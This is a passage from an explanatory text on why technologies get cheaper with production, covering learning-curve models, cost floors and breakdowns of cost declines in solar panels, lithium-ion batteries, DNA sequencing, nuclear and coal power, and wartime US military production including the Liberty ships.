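In most designs, some parts have more links than others. A part can get cheaper when engineers redesign it or another part that affects it, so how quickly its cost falls depends on whichever of these redesigns involves the fewest parts. For each part, McNerney and colleagues count how many parts that smallest redesign involves, and they call the highest count the design complexity. This number replaces d in the formula because the part that is hardest to improve eventually limits how fast the cost of the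 whole technology falls.

A machine might have four parts that cost $100 each. Engineers can change three of them independently, but a change to the fourth affects all four. At the model's long-run rates, a hundredfold increase in attempts cuts the three easy parts to $1 each and the hard one to about $32. The machine then costs about $35 instead of $400, and the hard part makes up 91% of that. Another hundredfold increase lowers the cost only to about $10. The learning rate has dropped even though the engineers are as skilled and active as before.

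A single bottleneck also makes cost fall in jumps. Changes to the part that is hardest to improve rarely succeed, but when one does, total cost drops sharply. If several parts are equally hard to improve, their drops average out into a smoother curve. But jumps alone don't prove there is a bottleneck. In Solow's later book, *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'*, smooth learning continues alongside innovations that arrive at random and suddenly reduce the labour needed.

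The model leaves out most of what engineers know, because its attempts at improvement are random and ignore earlier results. It also keeps the links between parts fixed, although engineers often improve a product by rearranging them. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge both limits and propose testing the model by comparing learning rates with design structure matrices, which chart how parts affect one another. The difficulty, γ, would complicate this test because nobody has a good way to measure it separately.

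Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, found a usable chart for only one technology whose rate of improvement they knew, so they turned to patents. They read 60 patents to see how inventors describe conflicts between parts, and chose six words or word roots, including "prevent", "overcome" and "undesirable". They then counted these words in about 100 highly cited patents for each of 27 technologies, whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. Technologies whose patents used fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which means the inverse count explains about 31% of the variation.

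This is modest support for the model, because a count of words like "prevent" is a crude measure of how parts interact, and inventors in an old field may write more about known problems for other reasons. There is also a physical reason to expect the pattern. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can keep the parts from disturbing one another. In an engine or a motor, the parts must match to transfer power efficiently, and they produce side effects such as heat that other parts must withstand.

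### Scale, research and borrowed improvements

McNerney and colleagues point out that their model works whether the attempts come from production, research or investment. Other mechanisms can produce Wright's curve, and some involve no learning by doing.

Economies of scale depend on yearly output, not cumulative production. But if yearly output grows by a steady percentage for long enough, cumulative production grows by the same percentage. If unit cost then falls by 20% with each doubling of yearly output, it also falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and the data will fit a learning curve perfectly even if producers have learned nothing. Mishina suggests that Wright may not have minded which measure he used, since he labelled his axis with the airplane's number in the sequence.

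Research can produce the same result. Shell (1966), in *Toward A Theory of Inventive Activity and Capital Accumulation*, agreed with Arrow that investment brings some technical progress but argued that a society can speed it up by spending more on research. In his model, the stock of technical knowledge, A, changes each year by:

ΔA = σ · a · Y − ρ · A

Y is total output, a is the share of output spent on research, σ is the share of inventions that succeed, and ρ is the rate at which knowledge decays. If a and σ are constant and ρ is zero, the knowledge gained since the start equals σ · a times cumulative output. Cost then falls as cumulative production rises, even though all the progress comes from research spending.

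Ouassou and colleagues describe a formula with separate learning rates for production and research spending. Suppose that doubling production cuts cost by 10% and doubling research spending cuts it by 11%. If the two always double together, cost falls by about 20% with each doubling, and a standard learning curve attributes the whole reduction to production. The curve's forecasts will be accurate as long as production and research spending keep growing together. But a government that doubles production alone, expecting cost to fall by 20%, will see it fall by only 10%.

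Improvements can also come from other industries. Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, mentions that fourteenth-century craftsmen used their experience of casting church bells to make bronze cannons, which were better than the wrought-iron kind. Ouassou and colleagues attribute much of the historical progress in solar panels to the semiconductor industry. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises the models of Muth, Auerswald and McNerney for leaving out the exchange of ideas between science and technology. The extended model that Basnet and Magee tested includes it:

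yearly rate of improvement = A · K/d

In this equation, K is the growth rate of a pool of ideas from all of science and technology, d is again the number of parts that each change affects, and A (not Shell's stock of knowledge) reflects how performance depends on the design. The equation doesn't include the industry's own production. If K, d and A are constant, performance improves exponentially over time, as in the generalized Moore's law, and differences in d still make some technologies improve faster than others.

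### Bounded learning and cost floors

A power law never reaches a lower limit, so taken literally it implies that any product can become almost free. Young found this hard to reconcile with history. People have always produced goods, and if production alone led to unlimited learning, technology should have improved steadily for thousands of years. Instead, for millennia Europeans used a harness that choked their horses, until the Avars brought a better one in the sixth century. China's technology advanced rapidly until the thirteenth century and then largely stagnated until the nineteenth, even though its population grew enormously, and with it the number of people gaining experience.

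Young concluded that each production process has a limited potential. Producers discover this potential through experience, quickly at first and then more slowly, until only a new invention can restart the learning. He also assumed that a new invention is usually worse than what it replaces. In his model, if a mature product takes 1 hour of labour, an equally useful one that is a step more advanced takes about 2.7 hours when it is new and 0.37 hours once producers have fully mastered it. Products further beyond current experience start at an even greater disadvantage.

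The steam engine followed this pattern. After James Watt invented the separate condenser in 1765, the engine was still used mainly to pump water out of mines. More precisely bored cylinders (1776) and gears that turned the piston's motion into rotation (1781) made it generally useful. Yet waterwheels and turbines supplied 48.2% of the primary power in American manufacturing as late as 1869.

In Young's model, invention and learning depend on each other. If markets are small or invention is expensive, nobody invents, and learning eventually stops. If markets are very large or invention is cheap, inventors get so far ahead of production experience that subsidising them further doesn't raise long-run growth. In between, policies aimed at either activity affect growth.

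The evidence for limits to learning from experience is suggestive. Young cites Head's (1991) study of British steel rails, which found that the effect of experience was indistinguishable from zero for the last 25 of 50 years. In another study he cites, on logarithmic scales, a curve that bends fitted the data no better than a straight line.

Jovanovic (1995) gives a simple formula for learning with a ceiling:

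dq/dt = b(c − q)

Here q is productivity, c is the ceiling and b is the speed. If a worker makes 10 items an hour, could eventually make 40, and closes half the remaining gap each year, hourly output will be 25 after one year, 32.5 after two and 36.25 after three. The worker can never become more than four times as productive, whereas under a power law the gains would never run out.

Cost can also reach a floor because learning affects only part of it. A factory can get better at assembling a product without making the metal or fuel it buys any cheaper. Ouassou and colleagues give the formula:

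C(x) = C₀ · [(1 − α) + α · (x/x₀)^(−b)]

C₀ is the cost when cumulative production is x₀, α is the share of that cost that learning can reduce, and b is the exponent of Wright's law. If a $100 product contains $30 of materials at a fixed price, and the other $70 falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, the first doubling cuts the total cost by 14%. An analyst who extended that rate would forecast $22 after ten doublings, which is less than the cost of the materials alone. The actual cost would be about $37.50, and the eleventh doubling would reduce it by only 4%.

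Input costs can put a floor under the cost of a technology's output. In a hydrogen study that Ouassou and colleagues review, the cost of building electrolysis plants fell by about 18% per doubling, but the cost of producing hydrogen barely fell because most of it was energy. The cost of coal similarly limits how cheaply coal plants can generate electricity. These floors depend on the design and on input prices, so engineers can lower them by using less material or switching to a cheaper one. The model of McNerney and colleagues has no floor because it allows the cost of every part to fall towards zero.

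### Observations that would separate the models

A smooth curve from a growing industry fits almost all of these explanations. The following observations would help to tell them apart:

- **Output falls sharply.** If economies of scale explain the curve, unit cost should rise again. If producers have learned, and don't forget, it should stay low.
- **Output jumps for reasons unrelated to cost**, as it did with wartime orders. Under learning by doing, cost should fall faster than before. If progress comes from outside the industry, the extra output should make no difference.
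- **Research and production change at different rates.** An industry that cuts its research budget while its output keeps growing would show how much of the fall in cost came from research.
- **A factory keeps its old equipment.** Continued improvement, as at Horndal, points to learning by the workers. Arrow's model predicts improvement only when new machines arrive.
- **Rival firms have very different amounts of experience.** If their costs fall together, they are probably sharing knowledge or buying better inputs from the same suppliers.
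- **Engineers chart the links between parts before anyone knows the learning rate.** The design-complexity model predicts slower progress for designs with more links, and a change in the learning rate after a redesign that removes some.
- **Cost stops falling while output keeps growing.** If the remaining cost is mostly materials or fuel, the product has reached a cost floor. If it is mostly labour, and a new process starts the decline again, Young's explanation fits better.

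## Cost breakdowns of solar panels, batteries, DNA sequencing and power plants

Engineers can often find out why a product's cost changed by comparing its itemized costs at two dates. They have done this for solar panels and batteries, which became much cheaper, and for power plants, some of which did not.

### How a breakdown works

A breakdown study starts with a formula that calculates a product's cost from factors engineers can measure, such as how much material it uses, what the material costs and what share of units pass inspection. Researchers fill in the formula for two dates and then divide the change in cost among those factors.

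Dividing a fall in cost among its causes is difficult because factors such as quantity and price multiply one another. If a part goes from using 10 grams of metal at $10 a gram to 5 grams at $4 a gram, its cost falls from $100 to $20. The lighter design alone would have saved $50 and the cheaper metal alone $60, which adds up to $110 rather than the actual $80. Counting the changes one after the other gives the right total, but the saving credited to each then depends on which is counted first.

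Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, split the change roughly as if every item had moved at a steady percentage rate between the two dates. For a cost that falls from C₁ to C₂ while one of its items falls from r₁ to r₂, the saving due to that item is:

saving = L · ln(r₁/r₂), where L = (C₁ − C₂)/(ln C₁ − ln C₂)

In the example, L is $49.70. The lighter design accounts for about $34 and the cheaper metal for about $46, which now add up to $80.

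The researchers then sort the items under broader causes: research, economies of scale and learning by doing. This step depends on judgement. Kavlak and her colleagues count an improvement as learning by doing only if it was small and came from routine production. If it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, they count it as research.

### Solar panels

For a solar panel, the formula is:

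cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per panel × yield)

Factory costs are labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. Kavlak and colleagues assume that these costs per panel fall by about 17% each time a factory doubles its output. The table gives some of the values they used, with money in 2015 dollars.

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per watt | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
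| Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Price of silicon per kilogram | $126 | $36 | $26 |
| Thickness of the silicon wafer (micrometres) | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Share of silicon that ends up in the wafer | 20% | 36% | 45% |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Typical factory output (megawatts a year) | 1 | 13 | 1,000 |

The cost per watt fell 96% in 32 years, and no single item explains most of it:

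| Cause | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per wafer area | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
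| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The last column mostly describes the years before 2001, because it shows shares of dollars saved and $25 of the $28 fall came in that period. After 2001 the cost still fell by almost three quarters, and larger factories were the biggest reason.

Kavlak and colleagues also grouped the items into broader causes, attributing 59% of the fall over the whole period to research, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning by doing. Most of the remainder came from the lower price of silicon before 2001, which they credited to the semiconductor industry. Until the mid-2000s, panel makers mainly used wafers that chip makers had rejected.

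The 7% attributed to learning by doing covers only improvements in yield. The researchers attributed larger wafers and silicon savings to research, though they say that factory experience may have contributed to both. If those two items were attributed entirely to experience, learning by doing and research would each account for about a third of the fall in cost. The low figure is therefore largely the result of a narrow definition, and it doesn't show that factory experience was unimportant.

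The results also depend on the formula. In an earlier breakdown of the same years, 1980 to 2001, Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the fall in cost to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed only 8% to them. Nemet had assumed that all costs, including materials, fall as factories grow, and had left out materials other than silicon. Both studies found that efficiency mattered a great deal.

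Solar panels have become much cheaper since 2012. In 2025, wholesale buyers paid roughly $0.10 per watt for standard panels from China. That price makes the fall in production cost look somewhat larger than it was, because many Chinese manufacturers were selling at a loss.

### Lithium-ion batteries

*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) applied the same method to battery cells. It compared typical cells from 1995–2000 with typical cells from 2010–2015, all in the standard cylindrical 18650 size and designed to store as much energy as possible. The estimated cost per kilowatt-hour of storage fell 74%, from about $810 to $210 in 2018 dollars.

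Fitting more charge into the same cylinder made the largest contribution, 38% of the fall. A cell's capacity rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours as manufacturers used better materials and packed more of them in. This lowers the cost per kilowatt-hour even of parts that haven't changed. A steel can that costs the same as before now holds 82% more charge, so its cost per unit of capacity is 45% lower.

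Cheaper materials for the cathode, the positive electrode, contributed another 18%. Part of that saving came from replacing some of the cobalt with nickel, manganese or aluminium. Lower factory costs accounted for 14%, as the typical plant grew from 27 million to 120 million cells a year, but this figure is very uncertain, ranging from 1% to 26% depending on which data the researchers used.

Ziegler and colleagues attribute 54% of the fall in battery costs to research, nearly 30% to economies of scale and 2% to learning by doing. As with solar panels, the figure for learning by doing covers little more than improvements in yield. Changes in the price of electrode materials could result from research, larger suppliers or the world metals market, so the researchers attributed them equally to all three. Research almost always still ranked first when they divided the changes differently.

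These savings all came after Sony and others had started selling lithium-ion batteries in the early 1990s, and Ziegler says in MIT's *Reasons behind lithium-ion batteries' rapid cost decline* that research "was still the biggest contributor to cost reduction." The timing of the research is more surprising than its share of the savings, because analysts sometimes assume that research matters mainly before a product goes on sale and that production experience matters more afterwards.

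Battery prices have also differed widely from costs. The average price was $2,140 per kilowatt-hour in 1995–2000, more than two and a half times the estimated cost, and $260 in 2010–2015, about a quarter above cost. Between those periods, price fell 88% and cost fell 74%. Some of the early gap may be an error, because most of the data on early cells come from near the end of the 1995–2000 period, when prices had dropped to about $990.

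Prices kept falling after the study's last year. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average price of a battery pack, which includes a casing and electronics as well as the cells, at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025.

### DNA sequencing

Solar panels and batteries got cheaper through many moderate improvements, but the cost of reading a human genome fell mostly in one four-year period, after laboratories changed their method. Since 2001, the US government's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost at the sequencing centres it funds. Kris Wetterstrand, who compiles the series, and Jonathan LoTempio give the full table in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

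| Period | Cost per genome at start | Cost per genome at end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 82% |
| October 2011 – May 2022 | $7,743 | $562 | 22% |

Until late 2007, the centres used a refined version of Sanger sequencing, which reads stretches of 500 to 600 bases, the letters of the genetic code. In January 2008 the series switches to "next-generation" machines, which read vast numbers of shorter fragments at once. These fragments, 75 to 150 bases long, are harder to piece together, so with most of these machines laboratories had to read each part of the genome about 30 times instead of 6. Sequencing a genome therefore meant reading 90 billion bases rather than 18 billion, but it still became far cheaper.

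Earlier data on sequencing costs did not show that the decline would speed up after 2007 or slow down later. A forecaster who extended the 2001–2007 trend would have expected a genome to cost about $1.3 million in October 2011, roughly 170 times the actual figure. Extending the 2007–2011 trend to 2022 would have been even less accurate, giving a cost of about a hundredth of a cent.

The series somewhat exaggerates the jump. Since 2008 it has measured the cost of re-reading a human genome with an existing one as a guide, which is easier than assembling one from scratch. It also leaves out the cost of developing new sequencing methods, as opposed to running them, and most of the work of analysing the results. These omissions could hardly account for a 900-fold fall in four years.

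Prices have continued to drop. Illumina (2025), the largest maker of sequencing machines, puts the price of sequencing a genome at around $200, down from $1,000 in 2015. In February 2026 its competitor Element Biosciences announced a machine that can do it for $100, according to Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe to toe with gene sequencing giant Illumina* (2026). These prices aren't directly comparable with the NHGRI series. Complete Genomics, also a sequencing company, explains in *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* that "$1,000 genome" refers to the cost of the chemicals alone, whereas NHGRI also counts labour, administration and the machines.

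### Nuclear power

Nuclear plants in the United States became more expensive as companies built more of them. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined the construction costs, excluding interest, of 107 plants. They estimated a learning rate of −115%, meaning the cost per kilowatt more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity.

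Companies kept changing designs, so such an average could hide progress within each one. The researchers therefore looked separately at the four standard reactor designs of which US companies had built more than 8 gigawatts. The cost rose for all four, and the first plant was the cheapest for three of them. Official guidelines and climate models meanwhile assumed that nuclear costs would fall by 1% to 10% per doubling.

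Eash-Gates and colleagues looked for the source of rising costs in a government database that divides the cost of one common type of nuclear plant into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, on-site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. The reactor design stayed the same. Explanations in the database include a rapid succession of new safety rules, repeated redesign and rework, and low worker morale.

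The researchers then studied the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, because they could reconstruct its cost from drawings. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, for different reasons in different decades. Until 1987 the building didn't change, but workers installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. In a survey of six plants from those years, craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools and materials or other crews were in the way.

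After 1987 the design changed. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor improves safety by relying on natural air flow for emergency cooling, but this requires a steel shell that stands apart from the concrete and supports itself. The building became more expensive, even though the new design also allowed cheaper steel and faster installation. The largest single cause of the increase in this period was the thickness of the shell, which is five times that of the old one.

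Safety rules, the usual explanation for the cost of nuclear power, directly explain only part of the rise in the cost of the containment building. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site, and about another 30% to research and redesign, some of it for safety reasons. The rest came from declining performance that they could not link directly to any rule. The split is rough because a rule can also slow work indirectly, for instance by making crews wait for revised drawings.

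France is the most important test of whether better organisation would have helped, because one state-owned utility built a large fleet of similar reactors there. Arnulf Grubler concluded in 2010 that costs had still risen steeply, and called the French programme a case of negative learning. He had to infer reactor costs from the utility's investment spending. In 2012 the French national audit office published actual construction costs, and Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used them to show that earlier studies had overestimated the increase. Later French reactors did cost more, but there were signs of learning among reactors of the same size and series. This is consistent with another result cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues, that costs in France fell when the same firm built the same model several times.

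Nuclear costs don't always rise. Japan's were stable between 1980 and 2011, and China and South Korea have built reactors faster than the world median, though hardly any independently checked cost data exist for those two countries. The American record shows that repeating a design is not enough to make it cheaper, but not whether it would get cheaper under steadier rules and with crews that move from one identical plant to the next.

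### Coal power

The cost of electricity from coal first fell for decades and then stopped falling. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed it for the United States from 1882 to 2006, using this formula:

cost per kWh = maintenance + (coal price + transport) / (energy per ton × efficiency) + yearly payment for the plant / yearly output

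Between 1902 and 1970, the cost of coal-fired electricity fell 90% in real terms. Higher efficiency accounted for 55% of the fall. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, and by the 1960s the average was about a third. Another 26% came from running plants for more hours of the year, as people began using electricity for more than street lighting.

From 1970 to 2006 the cost rose 57%, almost entirely because plants became more expensive to build. New pollution controls were one reason, with scrubbers adding about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%, but a large part of the increase remains unexplained. A plant with scrubbers is also a different product, since it has to meet a standard that earlier plants did not.

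McNerney and colleagues concluded that if construction costs started to fall again, fuel costs would soon stop the cost of coal-fired electricity from falling further. The average efficiency of US coal plants has stayed at 32–34% since the 1960s, and raising it from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by only 23%. Since 1984, fuel and capital have contributed about equally to the cost of electricity from coal, so even a plant that cost nothing to build would reduce that cost by slightly less than half.

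The price of coal itself showed no clear trend over about 130 years, and statistical tests could not distinguish its movements from a random walk. McNerney and colleagues suggest that this is typical of commodities. If everyone could predict that coal would be much cheaper in ten years, traders would sell it in advance and the price would drop now. Manufacturing costs can fall predictably because nobody can buy the next decade's knowledge today. Most products depend on both commodities and manufacturing, so the cost of coal power cannot fall below the changing price of the coal it burns.

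Solar panels burn no fuel, but the cost of their materials may still limit how cheap they can become. According to Kavlak and colleagues, materials other than silicon, such as glass and aluminium, rose from 32% of a panel's cost in 1980 to 51% in 2012. This limit isn't fixed, because those materials also became much cheaper per watt, partly because more efficient panels need less glass for the same output.

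### Unit size and customization

Solar panels and battery cells are small, and factories make millions of identical copies. Nuclear plants are enormous, and thousands of people assemble each one on a different site. Many researchers think this explains much of the difference in their costs.

Small units give manufacturers more chances to improve. A gigawatt of nuclear capacity is one large reactor, while a gigawatt of 400-watt solar panels is 2.5 million panels. If producers find cheaper methods through trial and error, as in Muth's model of random search, a panel maker can try hundreds of changes for the price of one reactor, and a failed experiment wastes a few panels instead of several billion dollars. The panel maker also gets results within days or weeks, while a reactor's designers may wait ten years to find out whether an idea worked.

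Customization also makes improvements harder to reuse. A factory can use an improvement on every later unit, but a builder who learns to pour concrete on one site may find different soil, suppliers and inspectors on the next. Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt argued in 2020 that a technology's rate of improvement depends on how complex its design is and how much producers have to adapt it to each user or place. The same year, Charlie Wilson and colleagues compared energy technologies of very different sizes in *Science* and found that those with smaller units tended to have higher learning rates and to spread faster.

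This evidence is only a correlation, and large and small technologies differ in more than size. A large plant usually faces stricter safety rules, more local opposition and fewer competing suppliers than a small appliance. Survivorship bias may also be stronger for small products, because a failed one leaves even less of a record than an abandoned power plant.

Coal plants fit the theory poorly because they are large and built on site, yet their construction cost per kilowatt fell about fivefold between 1902 and 1970. Part of the decline came from bigger units, which McNerney and colleagues estimate would by themselves have cut the cost per kilowatt by about 40% from 1908 to 1970. They warn that this estimate is shaky, because larger units can appear to cost more when the plants are grouped differently. Still, the long decline in cost shows that size alone doesn't prevent learning.

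Moving work into a factory doesn't guarantee savings. Builders of the AP1000 nuclear reactor used prefabricated steel modules in two of the main buildings to speed up construction. Workers still had to weld the modules together and install pipes and cables, and quality checks on the modules added more steps. At the two American sites, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Too few workers had the skills and training they needed. More practice might have fixed this, but the owners of South Carolina's two reactors abandoned them halfway through construction.

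The usual comparison of solar panels with nuclear plants is slightly unfair to nuclear power. The cost of a solar panel covers only the manufactured panel, while the cost of a nuclear plant includes land work, buildings and supervision. A solar farm needs some of those too, and their costs have not fallen as fast as the cost of panels. It would be fairer to compare complete solar farms with complete nuclear plants, or panels with the factory-made parts of a reactor.

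Size and customization are thus useful warning signs for a forecaster guessing a new product's learning rate, especially when considered together. A small, standardised, factory-made product has a good chance of becoming cheaper if people buy it, while a large plant that has to suit each site and satisfy changing rules has a poor one. Cost declines are much harder to predict for products in between, such as a large machine that a factory makes in identical copies.

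### What would have happened with less production

Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market contributed about 60% of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012. They added the contributions of economies of scale, learning by doing and half of the research, assuming that companies paid for that half because they expected sales. If company research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the share would be roughly a third.

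The savings credited to one factor can differ from how much higher the cost would have been without it. Larger factories are credited with $1.08 of the fall in cost per watt between 2001 and 2012. But if factories had stayed at their 2001 size and every other item in the formula had changed as it did, the formula would give a 2012 cost of about $1.74 per watt instead of $1.08, a difference of only $0.66. The two answers differ because the savings overlap. For example, higher efficiency and yield also reduced factory costs per watt, so there was less left for larger factories to save.

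The same overlap can make a change look less important than it was. Construction costs for coal plants fell by a factor of 5.4 between 1902 and 1970, but this decline accounts for only 12% of the fall in the cost of electricity. McNerney and colleagues point out that construction would have had a much larger share if the other improvements had not happened. They add that if construction costs had stayed high, they would have held back the whole technology.

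Even the figure of $1.74 assumes that everything else would have continued as before, which is doubtful. With smaller factories and fewer sales, companies would have had less money for research and less reason to spend it, and suppliers would have had less reason to make special glass or silicon for solar panels. Governments might have continued to fund research, or they might have lost interest. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, makes a related objection to Kavlak and colleagues' method. Green thinks panels would probably still be expensive without a series of lucky encounters between particular people and events, which a cost formula does not include.

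A cost breakdown can't show whether costs would have fallen without the growth in output, because it describes only what happened. Wartime orders offer a better test because they raised output for reasons unrelated to cost.

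## Whether production causes the fall, from wartime and factory data

When a product gets cheaper as its makers produce more of it, the extra production isn't necessarily the cause. Falling costs can also increase production, because people buy more when the price drops. Meanwhile, suppliers, universities and other industries keep making improvements that would have reached the producers even if production hadn't grown. A fitted learning rate combines these effects with whatever the producers learned.

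### How a fitted learning rate can mislead

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned about this problem in energy and climate models, many of which rely on learning rates. An invented example shows how large the error can be. A product's cost falls by 3% a year because its suppliers improve, however much its makers produce. Demand would grow by 5% a year at a constant price, and each 1% cut in price adds another 1% to sales. If price falls in line with cost, sales grow by about 8% a year. Eventually cumulative production grows at the same rate and doubles every 8.7 years, during which cost falls by 23%. An analyst would report a learning rate of 23%, although production caused none of the fall.

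With some real learning as well, Nordhaus's model gives:

fitted exponent = (a + b·d) / (d + a·ε)

Here a is the yearly fall in cost that would happen anyway, and b is the true exponent of Wright's law. Demand grows at the rate d when the price is constant, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If a is zero, the fitted exponent equals the true one. With the numbers above, it is much too high:

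| True learning rate | Fitted learning rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 20% | 33% |

A learning rate that overstates the effect of production can still forecast costs well. But in the case shown in the first row of the table, a subsidy that doubled cumulative production would not lower the cost at all.

Adding a time trend to the analysis rarely separates the effect of production from that of time, because cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate. If it grows by 10% a year while cost falls by 5%, the data fit perfectly with an exponent of 0.5 and no time trend, an exponent of 0.2 and a trend of 3% a year, or an exponent of zero and a trend of 5%. Booms and slumps in output would help to separate these cases, but they barely show up in cumulative production. In the data Nordhaus used, adding a time trend changed some of the exponents by more than a factor of ten.

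### American military production

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, looked for a period in which demand did not depend on cost, and chose the Second World War. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. In 1940, officials had 12 criteria for awarding contracts, including price. By March 1942 they had only three, and price was not one of them. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory." Orders also rose quickly, levelled off and then fell, so experience grew much less steadily than in peacetime industries.

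The researchers assembled three datasets. The first contains monthly labour hours per unit for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 products from the Ford Motor Company archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains price indices for contracts in ten branches and groupings of the War Department.

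They then estimated how much of the fall in cost accompanied the growth of experience, meaning cumulative production:

monthly change in ln(cost) = −a − b × monthly change in ln(experience)

The constant a is the time trend, which is the same for every product in a data set. Experience also includes a rough estimate of pre-war output for the unit costs and contract prices, but not for the labour hours. The table shows each value of b as a learning rate.

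| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Learning rate | Monthly fall due to the time trend | Trend's share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Lafond and his co-authors conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally. In the labour data, leaving out the trend raises the learning rate only from 14% to 16%, so these results are much more stable than Nordhaus's. Labour hours fell far faster than the other two measures, perhaps because the labour data mostly cover aircraft, which were improving quickly, or because factories were replacing labour with machinery.

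The researchers also tested whether costs fell because factories were making more per month, as economies of scale would imply. Across all three data sets, monthly output had very little effect once they had accounted for experience and time. For example, production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours needed per car kept falling. At Boeing's B-17 plant, however, Mishina found that productivity stopped growing when the company scaled down production.

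The contract-price results are the weakest of the three. With a time trend included, the effect of experience is not statistically significant, and it disappears if each branch has its own trend. The estimates of pre-war experience are also crude. American factories built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, so for the unit-cost data the researchers assumed that every model started with experience equal to 20% of its wartime output. For the P-61 fighter, of which 680 were built, this means prior experience of 136 planes. Other plausible assumptions often increase the time trend's share of the fall in costs, but not above about 70%.

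The time trend in the labour data is a fall of about 23% a year, which is much too fast for ordinary peacetime progress. It probably includes wartime changes that helped many products at once, such as the spread of mass-production methods. These changes did not depend on experience with any one product, but some might not have happened without the war's enormous demand.

The results support subsidies for early production, but with lower expectations of how much they will reduce costs. Suppose a product's cost falls by 8% a year while its cumulative production grows by 20%. If experience explains the whole fall, the learning rate is 24%. If it explains half, the learning rate is 13%, and the other half of the fall, 4% a year, would happen without any subsidy. A programme that doubled cumulative production would then lower the cost by 13%, the same reduction the government would get by waiting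 about three and a half years. The programme may still be worth paying for if the product is urgently needed. Lafond and colleagues also found that the effect of experience varies greatly between products, so they advise governments to check a product's own history before subsidising it. They also recommend broader support for research and innovation.

### The Liberty ships

If production lowers cost, the reason may not be learning by doing. Lafond and colleagues would count any improvement that grew with a product's cumulative output as an effect of experience, even if it came from research or better equipment. Economists have debated this distinction mainly using the example of the Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that the United States built during the war.

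Sixteen American shipyards delivered 2,580 Liberty ships in four years. Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, spent 1.73 million hours of labour on its first ship and only 406,000 on its quickest. Allan Searle reported in 1945 that the hours per ship fell by 12% to 24% with each doubling of a yard's cumulative output. Twenty years later, Leonard Rapping tried to separate the effect of experience from that of capital, meaning buildings and equipment. He had no data on equipment, so he measured capital by the number of berths in each yard, which hardly changed. His results seemed to show that experience had caused the gains, and the economist Robert Lucas later praised "the cleanness of the experiment."

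Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used government records to show that wartime shipbuilding did not isolate the effect of experience, because investment in equipment was rising too. Calship, for example, laid its first keel before its yard was finished. The money approved for its first 14 berths and their supporting facilities was only a third of what the government eventually authorised. Much of the rest paid for larger cranes, welding equipment and buildings for assembling big sections of a ship before they were lifted into place. The yard's cumulative investment and cumulative output rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.91 between their logarithms, so an analyst without data on equipment would attribute its effect to experience.

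The investment might have resulted from learning, if managers had discovered through experience which equipment they needed. Thompson argues against this, noting that the main expansions came immediately after large new orders. The government approved one in January 1942, just after the United States entered the war, and another that June, after submarines had sunk more ships than expected.

The ships also became more prone to fracture. In January 1943 the *Schenectady*, a tanker built under the same programme, broke in two in calm water at its dock, 24 hours after completion. By June 1946, 103 Liberty vessels had suffered fractures that sank or endangered them, and another 291 had less serious ones. Inspectors found careless welding and even fraud, encouraged by bonuses for fast work. At Calship, ships that took fewer hours to build were more likely to fracture. Before the government ordered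 design changes in 1943, the estimated chance of a fracture rose from almost zero for the slowest-built ships to nearly a third for the fastest-built.

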